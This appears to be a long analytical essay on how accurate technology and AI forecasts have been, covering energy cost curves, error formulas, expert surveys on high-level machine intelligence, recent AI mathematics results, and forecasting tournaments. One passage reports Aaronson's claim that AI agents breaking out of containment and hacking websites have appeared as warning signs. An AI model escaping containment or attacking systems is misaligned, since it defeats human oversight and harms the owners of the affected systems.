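In 2015, researchers led by Berkeley Lab, a US government laboratory, surveyed wind-power experts about future costs. Each expert gave a median, a high and a low forecast, with only a 10% chance that costs would fall below the low one. Within five years, costs had fallen below even the typical low forecast. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* (2021) says that "the experts from 2015 got it wrong", and that virtually everyone else forecasting at the time did too. It suggests several causes, including competitive auctions, larger turbines and low interest rates, but calls them speculation.

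A forecaster using Wright's law would have missed the fall in onshore wind costs by about as much as the experts did, because the cost of electricity fell by 35–46% for each doubling of capacity, two to four times the long-term rate. For offshore wind, extrapolation would have done worse than the experts. Costs had risen between 2000 and 2014, so a trend line would probably have pointed up. The experts correctly expected costs to fall, though they badly underestimated how fast. This is the best example in the energy literature of experts knowing about a change that the data didn't yet show.

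The team repeated the survey in 2020 with 140 experts. The 2015 survey had supplied a default figure for current costs, which may have anchored people's answers, so the new one asked respondents to estimate current costs themselves. The new cost forecasts for 2050 were about half the old ones, but the experts expected roughly the same percentage reductions from the new starting point as the earlier group had expected from the old one. They accepted that wind power had become cheaper but did not conclude that it would keep getting cheaper so quickly.

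That may have been sensible, since interest rates don't fall forever, or it may have repeated the same mistake. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) cites recent studies in which many projections were still too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries.

### How wrong a trend forecast should be

A forecast is much more useful if it comes with a realistic error. Farmer and Lafond derived one for Moore's law by treating the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year, log cost changes by a constant amount (the drift) plus a random shock:

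y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is log cost, μ is the drift and n is a shock with mean zero and standard deviation K. Unlike deviations from a fixed trend line, these shocks are permanent. If a shortage makes solar panels unusually expensive this year, the forecaster starts from the new price and doesn't expect it to drop back to the old line.

To forecast τ years ahead, you average the last m yearly changes to estimate the drift, multiply by τ, and add the result to today's log cost. This can go wrong in two ways. New shocks will accumulate, which adds K²τ to the expected squared error. The estimate of the drift will also be slightly off, and that mistake grows with every year of the forecast, which adds K²τ²/m. Together:

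expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m) × (m−1)/(m−3)

The last factor is needed because K also has to be estimated from the same record. The factor is close to 1 for a long record but matters a lot for a short one.

For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes, with a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15. The price in 2013 was $0.82 per watt. Ten years of drift multiply it by e^(−1), which gives a forecast of about $0.30 for 2023. The expected squared error is 0.0225 × (10 + 100/33) × 32/30, or about 0.31, and its square root is 0.56. This error is in the logarithm of the price, so the typical miss is a factor of e^0.56, or about 1.7, in either direction, giving a range of roughly $0.17 to $0.53.

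The table shows how that factor changes with the distance of the forecast and the length of the record, keeping K at 0.15.

| Years ahead | Typical miss with 33 yearly changes | Typical miss with 5 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | factor of 1.5 | factor of 2.0 |
| 10 | factor of 1.7 | factor of 3.2 |
| 20 | factor of 2.4 | factor of 8.3 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on their 53 technologies, from transistors to beer, by hindcasting, which means forecasting past years using only data from before them. They made forecasts from every year they could, each time using only the six most recent years of costs, for a total of 8,212 forecasts.

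Errors grew with how far ahead the forecast looked, about as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to shocks that partly carry over from one year to the next, and they added a correction. With the correction, the 95% range for the price of solar panels in 2023 runs from about 7 cents to $1.29. The top of that range is well above the 2013 price, so even after 33 years of steady decline, the trend forecast leaves a small chance that panels will get more expensive over the next ten.

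They also found that trend forecasts can be too optimistic. More than about 11 years ahead, actual progress tended to be slightly slower than the trend implied, although few of their series were long enough to test this. Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. The cost of DNA sequencing fell fastest, with a drift of −0.84, and its yearly shocks had a standard deviation of 0.83, more than five times that of solar panels.

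### Forecasts of what will exist

Cost forecasts are for technologies already on sale. A few studies have instead checked predictions that a new technology would arrive, which is closer to what AI forecasters try to do.

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) examines 81 predictions from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020, drawn from five sources, including an adventure novel. Ten senior scientists working for the US Army made 637 assessments of how far the predictions had come true, on a scale from 0 to 1. A prediction counted as entirely true if any technologically developed country had a tested prototype, a product on sale or a system in use, even experimentally. The forecasters did well by this standard. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025) puts the accuracy of such forecasts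 at 76% or better, depending on the definition.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) looked at technology forecasts of all kinds, and its results were far less encouraging. New Space Economy (2026) explains that a forecast needed a technology, an event, a time frame and enough detail for someone to check it later. According to Kott and Perconti's summary, about 38% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14% of those for 11 years or more.

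Much of the gap between 76% and 14% probably comes from the scoring. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year. If someone in 1995 predicted robot scouts by 2020, 25 years ahead, the scouts had to appear within seven and a half years of 2020. If an army first used them in 2005, Fye and colleagues would have recorded a miss, while Kott and Perconti would have recorded a complete success, because they asked only whether the technology existed by 2020. Their 76% shows that military writers could identify coming technologies, but it is almost no evidence of whether they could predict when those technologies would arrive.

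Fye and colleagues found that quantitative methods gave the most accurate forecasts of timing, but a larger share of the events that experts predicted eventually happened. They concluded that experts are best at predicting *if* something will occur and quantitative methods at predicting *when*. This division of labor would be very useful for forecasting AI if it held up. But nobody gave the experts and the quantitative forecasters the same questions, so the experts may have predicted events that were more likely to happen. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, so the pessimism in the energy studies may not be typical of technology.

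Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* finds it hard to learn much from either of these reviews. Old forecasts are often vague. One from 1964 predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 without explaining what would count. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities. Above all, there is usually no baseline, so a high score may only mean that the questions were easy. Kott and Perconti made the vagueness somewhat worse by rewriting predictions like "this may be possible if research goes well" as plain statements that it would happen.

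One small study does have an obvious baseline, which is chance. Kott and Perconti describe a 1981 exercise on mental health care in which forecasters predicted that nine developments would occur within 30 years and that nine others wouldn't. The forecasters were right about 13 of the 18. Coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in twenty, so this is mild evidence that some people can forecast 30 years ahead in their own field.

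Results also depend heavily on the field. In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports that a panel judged fewer than half of them good and timely, but about 80% of those in computers and communication. That higher rate may not apply to forecasts of transformative AI, because Kahn and Wiener were mostly forecasting during a long period in which chips kept getting cheaper and faster, and the step to transformative AI may not continue that trend.

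### How much of this carries over to AI

The strongest evidence for extrapolation comes from forecasts of costs, whereas forecasting transformative AI means predicting when a capability will arrive. Studies of arrivals are more relevant, but they have weaker designs, and most don't compare experts with a trend. Only Fye and colleagues do, and the expert forecasts and extrapolations they compared addressed different questions. So nobody has shown that extrapolation beats experts at dating a new capability. There is little research even on the easier problem. For *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) searched for work on trend extrapolation and found 25 relevant articles among an initial 5,498.

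The results apply best to the parts of AI that resemble a cost curve, such as the price of running a model at a given level of ability, or perhaps METR's time horizons. Even for these, Farmer and Lafond's formula suggests wide margins of error. METR's series begins in 2019, so it is closer to the table's five-change column than to its 33-change column. It has also risen faster than any cost in their data has fallen, and the costs that fell fast were the least predictable.

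Meng and colleagues' six technologies also provide less evidence than six independent cases would. All six belong to the same industry, and the same subsidies, climate policies and cheap loans affected many of them during the same decade. If the same unforeseen policies made all the forecasts too pessimistic, the experts made one mistake, not six. This is weak evidence that experts generally underestimate technology, and an even weaker reason to shift every AI forecast a few years earlier. Overconfidence does seem likely to carry over to AI forecasts, because it appears among many groups of experts, whether their forecasts were too high or too low.

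Finally, these studies mostly cover technologies that succeeded. A product that never reaches the market has no cost curve to extrapolate. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* looked at 40 technologies that *MIT Technology Review* had picked as coming breakthroughs, and found that only four had passed $10 billion in sales 10 to 15 years later. The threshold is high and the period fairly short, but the result suggests that many promising technologies would be missing from a database of long price records.

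Farmer and Lafond narrowed their sample further, from 66 technologies to 53, by dropping those whose costs showed no statistically significant decline over the whole record. A forecaster partway through that record couldn't have known which ones to drop. One of the 13 they dropped was nuclear power. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and solar cells had their first practical use on a satellite in 1958. Since then, the cost of nuclear electricity has risen by a factor of two or three, while solar panels have become more than 2,000 times cheaper. In 1960, neither had enough of a price history to extrapolate, so a forecaster would have had to rely on judgment to predict which would get cheaper.

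## Past predictions and surveys of AI researchers

People have been predicting the arrival of human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of the dates they gave have now passed. For most of that time they had no trend to extrapolate, so they relied almost entirely on judgment.

### Ninety-five dated predictions

Armstrong and Sotala started from a database of 257 AI predictions, which two researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected by searching the literature from the 1950s onward. Of these, 95 gave a date for a machine that could match human cognitive performance. A conditional prediction, such as Robin Hanson's that cheap and easily copied human-level AI would cause mass unemployment, gives no date to check.

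Some predictors name a year, some give a range of decades, and others give a date by which they see an even chance of AI. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each prediction to a single "median AI" date, taking the midpoint of a range or the date given for an even chance. This makes the predictions easy to compare, but it discards the uncertainty. For example, they would record 2050 both for someone who wrote "between 2020 and 2080" and for someone who was certain of 2050.

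The experts contradicted one another considerably. As a group, their predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like older predictions that had already failed. Experts and non-experts both tended to predict that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years.

If people always say AI is "about 20 years" away, the predicted date moves a year later every year. A researcher in 1960 predicts 1980, and a researcher in 1990 predicts 2010. We can then learn something about forecasters' habits from these predictions, but very little about AI. Still, the latest prediction isn't wrong just because the earlier ones were. Someone who said "20 years" in 2010 was predicting 2030, which may turn out to be about right.

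Armstrong and Sotala also tested the suspicion, sometimes called the Maes–Garreau law, that people predict AI will arrive shortly before their own deaths, in time for them to benefit from it. They compared the predicted dates with each predictor's life expectancy. If the suspicion were correct, the dates would cluster shortly before each person's expected death, and older people would predict earlier dates than younger ones. Armstrong and Sotala found no evidence for this.

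An obvious weakness of the database is that it includes only people who chose to publish a date, and a researcher who thinks nobody can know when AI will arrive has no reason to publish one. Most of the dates were also still in the future in 2012, so the comparison between experts and non-experts mostly measures how similar their predictions were, and only partly which group was right.

### Famous misses in both directions

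In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that by 2000 a computer would be able to pass for human in about 30% of short typed conversations. Five years later, John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, where ten people would spend two months working on machines that use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these problems. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines the Dartmouth proposal as one of five case studies. McCarthy and his colleagues were as qualified as anyone to make this prediction, since their workshop more or less founded the field, but the advances took decades.

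Herbert Simon, an economist and another founder of AI, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. That capability is close to the modern definition of HLMI, and Simon's date of 1985 was too early by at least 41 years. His twenty-year timeframe falls in the middle of Armstrong and Sotala's cluster.

Other predictions put milestones far too late. In 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at the board game Go. The program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 19 years later.

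Heads of AI companies have mostly predicted advances too early. In April 2024, Elon Musk of xAI said AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human by the following year, or within two years. In March 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Six months later, this wasn't true of the software industry as a whole, though it may have been true within Anthropic.

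Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, judges the executives more favorably in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He compared forecasts from several groups with 18 months of progress and found that company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Things they expected in six months took six to 18. We don't yet know whether such delays grow in proportion to the length of the forecast, but if they do, AGI predicted in three years could take nine.

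Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's recent progress in mathematics. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dismissed his July 2025 forecast as "pure fantasy", but by the autumn of 2026 it had proved correct. One success is weak evidence of forecasting skill, especially as people remember famous forecasters' correct predictions better than their wrong ones.

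Several well-known people publicly changed their views in 2026. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago, many of his colleagues thought an AI takeover would at least come with warning signs, such as AI agents breaking out of containment and hacking websites together, or AI solving major mathematical problems. He says those signs have now appeared, and complains that skeptics keep replacing each fulfilled condition with a new one. His argument would be stronger if somebody had written down the original conditions with a date, because he is reconstructing them from memory.

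Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, now thinks there is a real risk that people will very soon lose control of AI permanently, with disastrous results (reported in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). In March 2025, Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. He now thinks he underestimated the pace of AI progress.

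All three moved in the same direction, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because people whose views haven't changed seldom announce it. Aaronson and Christiano were also writing about danger, which is related to but distinct from when transformative AI will arrive.

### How the main survey works

Surveys avoid some of these problems by asking a large group the same question, including people who would never have volunteered a date. An early survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), found that the median respondent gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

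The longest-running survey is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace leads at the research project AI Impacts. It has had four rounds, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. The questions have stayed almost identical, so AI Impacts can compare the answers over time.

For the 2023 round, AI Impacts collected the names of everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues, and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, or 92%. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a pilot that offered payment to one random group of 1,003 researchers but not to another of the same size. After seeing the response rates, AI Impacts offered everyone $50. About 8% of the emails bounced, which left 18,459 working addresses. Of the people at those addresses, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question.

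AI Impacts showed most respondents a random selection of the questions, so that it could ask about more subjects without making the survey longer. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about HLMI and 774 answered the one about full automation of labor (FAOL).

Both questions came in two forms. Half of the respondents estimated in how many years there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. The other half estimated the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Either way, each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability.

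AI Impacts then fits a gamma distribution to each person's three pairs. This is a family of curves often used for waiting times, with one parameter, *k*, that controls the shape and another, θ, that stretches the curve over time. When *k* is 2, the probability that HLMI has arrived within *t* years is:

F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/θ) × e^(−t/θ)

Suppose Carla thinks there is a 10% chance of HLMI within 8 years, a 50% chance within 25 and a 90% chance within 58. If θ is 15, the formula gives the same three probabilities after rounding, so the curve fits her answers well. Most people's answers fit less closely, because a curve with two parameters can't pass through every possible set of three points.

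Every gamma curve also eventually rises to 100%, so the results cannot represent a respondent who believes there is a 30% chance that machines will *never* do every task better than humans. If that respondent gives low probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years, the fitted curve puts HLMI very far in the future.

Finally, AI Impacts averages the heights of all the curves in each year. Suppose David expects everything to take four times as long as Carla does, so that his even-odds date is about 101 years away and hers is 25. Their average curve passes 50% after about 47 years, which is 16 years sooner than the midpoint between their two dates, 63 years. Adamczewski says an analyst can't avoid choices of this kind.

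### What the researchers predicted

In the 2023 survey, the average forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047, compared with 2060 in the survey a year earlier. The corresponding date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved from 2164 to 2116. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date had moved by only about a year, according to AI Impacts.

The 13-year jump probably has a lot to do with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released between the two surveys. Part of the shift could also come from asking different people. AI Impacts invited authors from only two venues in 2022, and some of the four it later added cover a wider range of AI topics.

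The predictions Armstrong and Sotala collected tended to put AI about 20 years away, but survey respondents haven't always done so. They gave HLMI even odds of arriving within about 45 years in 2016, 38 years in 2022 and 24 years in 2023. The first two forecasts both imply a date around 2060. The 2023 figure falls within the range where the earlier predictions clustered, which may still trouble readers who distrust "20 years away" forecasts.

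None of these questions is about transformative AI. In the closest one, respondents assumed that HLMI exists and estimated the chance that technological progress would then speed up dramatically, for example tenfold. The median answer was 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty. So a typical respondent expected a transformation to follow HLMI, but thought it could easily take decades.

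Another group evaluated the argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. About 53% gave this argument at least roughly even odds of being broadly correct. That sounds more dramatic than a 20% chance within two years, but the two questions cover different periods and start from slightly different events.

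AI Impacts carried out the fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The title summarizes the findings as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". By publication, the responses were 21 months old, and events had already overtaken one of the forecasts.

A steady movement toward earlier dates is a reason to doubt the forecasts. If researchers had taken account of everything they knew, they would sometimes be surprised by fast progress and sometimes by slow progress, so their dates would move both ways. Four survey rounds are too few to establish a pattern, but they are consistent with AI researchers having been slow to take account of the progress they saw.

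### Why 2047 and 2116 can't both be right

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is close to a logical contradiction. Once HLMI exists, unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than a person. Occupations are made up of tasks. A bookkeeper, for example, records payments, chases missing receipts, answers the owner's questions and decides what to do next. Machines that can do all of these tasks can do the whole occupation, and the same goes for every other occupation. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, or at most very slightly later.

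Anybody's probability of FAOL by a given year should therefore be at least as high as their probability of HLMI by that year. If this is true of each respondent, it's also true of their average probabilities. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to the two questions, so the two groups should have started with similar views. This means the FAOL curve should reach 50% by 2047.

The forecast for full automation of labor (FAOL) reaches 50% in 2116. Even the early forecasts are out of order, because Grace and colleagues report a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 but a 10% chance of FAOL only by 2037.

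One defense of the respondents is that the HLMI question leaves out tasks where being human is itself an advantage, and the FAOL question doesn't. Someone who thinks people will always want human priests could consistently say that FAOL will never happen. But this person would have to deny that machines could do the work better even in principle, and a large share of respondents would have to agree to produce the 69-year gap.

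The HLMI question is also conditional on science continuing without major disruption, while the published wording of the FAOL question has no such condition. A war or a ban could delay FAOL. But if FAOL has a 20% chance by 2047 and HLMI has a 50% chance by then without a disruption, respondents would need to put the chance of a disruption at 60% or more for the two numbers to be consistent, and few people seem to think it is that high.

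A likelier explanation is that the two questions make respondents think of different things. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when AI would automate several particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about a job that is very hard to automate will probably give a later date than someone who has just read a definition of an intelligent machine.

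The 2116 date also depends heavily on the fitted gamma curves. It is 93 years after the survey, while the fixed-years version of the HLMI question stops at 40 years. If the FAOL question used similar years, the half of the group given that version made no direct estimates for the 2100s, and their probabilities for those years come only from the curves.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the contrast "makes no sense", and in *AI Impacts Survey* he recommends using 2047 as the researchers' real opinion and treating 2116 as meaningful only for comparison with past and future answers to the same question. This is reasonable, but the contradiction shows only that at least one answer is wrong, not which one. Somebody could argue that respondents thought harder about FAOL, since they had to imagine real jobs. To prefer 2047 we need some other reason, such as AI's recent progress, and then our conclusion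 depends more on our own opinion of AI than on the survey.

### Asking for years or for probabilities

People give later dates when a survey supplies the years and asks for probabilities than when it supplies the probabilities and asks for years, although the choice should make no difference to a careful forecaster. Grace gave an example from the 2016 round in a 2017 blog post. The median answer was 40 years when the survey asked how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 50% chance, but the median probability was only 30% when it asked how likely HLMI was within 40 years.

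These two answers conflict. If half of one group think the odds will reach 50% within 40 years, then half of a similar group should give a probability of at least 50% for 40 years, and the median should be 50%. The median was 20 percentage points lower entirely because of the wording.

One possible reason is that respondents who are unsure about HLMI may express doubt by entering a low number when asked to fill in a probability, although a low probability is a fairly strong claim. When asked to fill in a number of years, they have no obvious way to say "I don't know" and may fall back on a figure like 20 or 40.

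AI Impacts gives each half of the respondents a different wording of the question and averages all the curves together, which makes the combined forecast less dependent on one wording. The 2047 forecast is therefore a compromise between the answers of two groups to what should have been the same question.

Wording can have far larger effects on small probabilities. In a 2023 study that AI Impacts' *FAQ* discusses, Ezra Karger and colleagues gave people examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then asked for the probability of human extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were lower than usual by a factor of almost a million. Grace replies that, as far as she knows, researchers have seen this effect only once. She also doubts that people who enter 5% mean something tiny, because someone who believed the chance was 0.0001% would naturally round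 it to 0% or 1%.

Her reply seems right about extinction, since the median answer was 5% or 10% in every version of the question. It is less convincing about dates, because AI Impacts' own experiments show that changes in wording shift the answers in a consistent direction.

### Who answers, and who doesn't

The most common complaint about the survey is that only 15% of the researchers who received it responded. Grace argues in the FAQ that this rate is normal or even good for a survey of this kind. A review of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but surveys sent to more than 20,000 people tended to get about 10%. A similar survey of AI researchers in 2025 got 4%.

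A low response rate biases a survey's results only if the people who respond think differently from those who don't. In particular, people who fear AI might be more likely to take part. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by writing to each author individually and describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Varying the logos and affiliations on the invitation in 2022 made no systematic difference to response rates. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey.

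Respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction or something similarly bad, the same as the whole sample. This is the best evidence against selection bias, because these respondents are unlikely to have joined the survey out of fear.

AI Impacts also looked up details about the people who didn't respond. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person on the list, women were about 66% as likely, and people who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely. Those from the last group who responded expected HLMI earlier than other respondents did, so a representative sample might have produced a date slightly earlier than 2047.

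This is a good defense against the claim that AI safety enthusiasts produced the results on extinction, but a less complete one for dates. Comparing demographic groups can't detect differences of opinion within a group. For instance, young American men who expect slow progress might find the survey silly and delete the email. If the 85% who didn't answer expected HLMI ten years later on average than those who did, the average for everyone invited would be eight and a half years later than the respondents' average. Grace mentions an informal poll of non-respondents from the 2024 round in which two out of twelve gave objections to this kind of research among their reasons, but twelve replies are too few to settle much about tens of thousands of people.

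Grace acknowledges a more serious problem, which a higher response rate wouldn't fix. The experts disagree so widely that most of them must be far off, and their answers change with the wording of the questions. She describes their forecasts as rough estimates and says a trustworthy quantitative model would be better where one exists. She defends the survey because governments are already making decisions that depend on the future of AI, and the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. The survey also has a use that doesn't depend on accurate forecasts, since Grace says it disproved the common belief that nobody who works in AI worries about catastrophe.

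A researcher can also get on the list with a single paper on a narrow topic, such as a faster way to label images. The conditions for expertise suggest that such work teaches researchers little about when machines will do everything, and no sampling method can correct for that lack of knowledge.

### Milestones that have come due

HLMI hasn't arrived, but AI Impacts also asks about smaller achievements. The 2023 survey covered 39 tasks, with around 250 estimates for each. A task counts as feasible when one of the best-funded labs could get an AI to do it within a year if it chose to. The table compares some forecasts with what has happened so far. The 2016 forecasts for truck drivers and surgeons are for whole occupations.

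| Milestone | Survey round | Even-odds date | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a good high-school essay | 2016 | 2026 | Early, by about 2023 |
| Drive a truck | 2016 | 2027 | Driverless on a few routes only |
| Work as a surgeon | 2016 | 2053 | Not yet |
| Build a payment processing site | 2023 | 2028 or before | Early |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 2024 | About 2054 | Early, in 2026 |

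About half of milestones should arrive before their even-odds dates, so an early arrival doesn't necessarily mean the forecast was wrong. But every milestone here that AI has reached came early, and all of them involve text, code or symbols. AI has not yet reached the milestones for physical jobs. This selection isn't a fair sample of the tasks, but it suggests that researchers misjudged some kinds of work much more than others. In 2023 they were already predicting earlier dates for most of the 32 tasks that also appeared in the 2022 survey.

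The mathematics forecast was by far the least accurate. In December 2024, the median estimate was that AI wouldn't solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. AI solved the Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow in September 2026, according to Todd.

In October, OpenAI released hundreds of papers with results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of the results are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. Of all the results, 42% come with complete computer-checkable proofs. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000.

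The Riemann hypothesis, also a Millennium Prize problem, was proved on November 20. Armstrong and Sotala had used it in 2012 as their example of progress whose timing nobody can predict. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, credits the proof to Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, working with the company's internal Claude models. Volunteers who maintain the proof-checking language Lean and its mathematics library verified the proof.

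A median of 2054 doesn't rule out a solution in 2026, so how badly the researchers did depends on how much probability they gave to an early one. If a respondent with an even-odds date 30 years away thought a solution was equally likely in every year until it came, they gave it a chance of about 4% within 21 months. With Carla's curve instead, stretched so that its midpoint is at 30 years, the chance is less than half a percent. So a typical respondent saw something happen that they had considered very unlikely.

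Many others made similar errors. Todd gave a similar event a 7% chance by the end of 2027, which he now calls "woefully off". In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. Expectations had still not fully adjusted after the results of September and October. Zvi (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that, according to the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, forecasters a week before the proof still expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unsolved until 2035.

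Todd gives two reasons for his error. He didn't expect AI to so quickly master FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems with known answers. He also expected a bigger gap between solving such problems and having new ideas. Many of the surveyed researchers may have made the same assumption, which seemed sensible in 2024.

Respondents may also have imagined a system that could solve any famous problem on request. The survey asked only about solving one, which a much weaker system could do with enough attempts, even if most of them failed. OpenAI's model tried roughly 4,000 problems, produced results on 372, and fully solved about 6% of the 4,000.

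Yudkowsky argues that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis answers a related objection, that AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. People had named this problem as a warning sign for decades, so nobody could have chosen it after the fact. He also thinks the methods behind the proof should work for anything that can be tested definitively, including some of the work of improving AI.

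If that is true, 2047 is probably too late for HLMI as well, since AI that speeds up AI research would be able to do the other tasks sooner. But mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check a proof in minutes, little is lost when an attempt fails, and the work isn't physical. HLMI requires machines to outdo people at *every* task, including wiring houses and calming patients, where checking is slow and mistakes are serious. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they were right.

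The mathematics result is therefore good evidence that AI researchers can be wrong by decades about what AI will be able to do, but only moderate evidence about the date of HLMI. The next few years won't test their HLMI forecast very severely. They gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, so they allowed for an early arrival, and if it hasn't arrived by the start of 2028, they thought that was the likely outcome.

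## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels checked against outcomes

In a forecasting tournament, the organizers choose questions that will have a definite answer, record each person's forecast and reward the people who come closest. Surveys are less strict because they collect opinions without scoring them. For example, researchers told AI Impacts that AI probably wouldn't solve a famous mathematical problem until about 2054, and nobody will penalize them if they are wrong.

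### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for the tournament.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* explains that most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in some year of the US intelligence community's forecasting tournament, and the rest by doing very well on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open. The tournament's experts typically worked on one of its subjects at a university, research lab or think tank, and many presumably had no special knowledge of AI.

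Participants went through four stages. They first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. Next, the organizers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the combined groups debated the questions again and submitted new forecasts. In the final stage, participants could make further changes. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes prizes for accuracy on the questions about 2024 and 2030, payable once those dates had passed. The organizers also rewarded arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate, because they wanted to know whether opponents could persuade each other.

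By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

### Four AI outcomes that both groups thought unlikely

The table gives the probability that each group had put on what AI went on to achieve.

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
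|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

For the three benchmarks, the percentage is presumably the chance of a score at least that high. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will sometimes see a result in the top tenth of their range, so a low percentage isn't necessarily a mistake. But over many questions, results should land in the top half of the range as often as in the bottom half, so the percentages should average about 50%.

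Four numbers drawn at random between 0 and 100 will average 24.6 or less about one time in 25, and 9.7 or less about one time in a thousand. So the experts might just have been unlucky, but the superforecasters almost certainly expected too little progress. Both calculations somewhat overstate the evidence against the forecasters, because they treat the four results as independent, even though general advances in language models contributed to all of them.

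An earlier, smaller contest had a similar result. Between 2021 and 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of scores on MATH and other benchmarks. Sarma and colleagues report that AI experts and superforecasters both guessed too low, and that actual scores were far into the upper tail of their forecasts. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, but superforecasters were still guessing too low.

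### Why the two groups finished level

Despite these results, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields had almost the same accuracy across all 38 questions. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant.

This is partly because only some of the questions were about AI, and because squared-error scoring gives similar penalties to two people who both thought an event very unlikely. For the Olympiad medal, a forecaster who said 2.3% gets a Brier penalty of 0.95 and one who said 8.6% gets 0.84.

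The experts were also less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology, though both groups' median forecasts were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The median forecasts were 0.32 million tonnes from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

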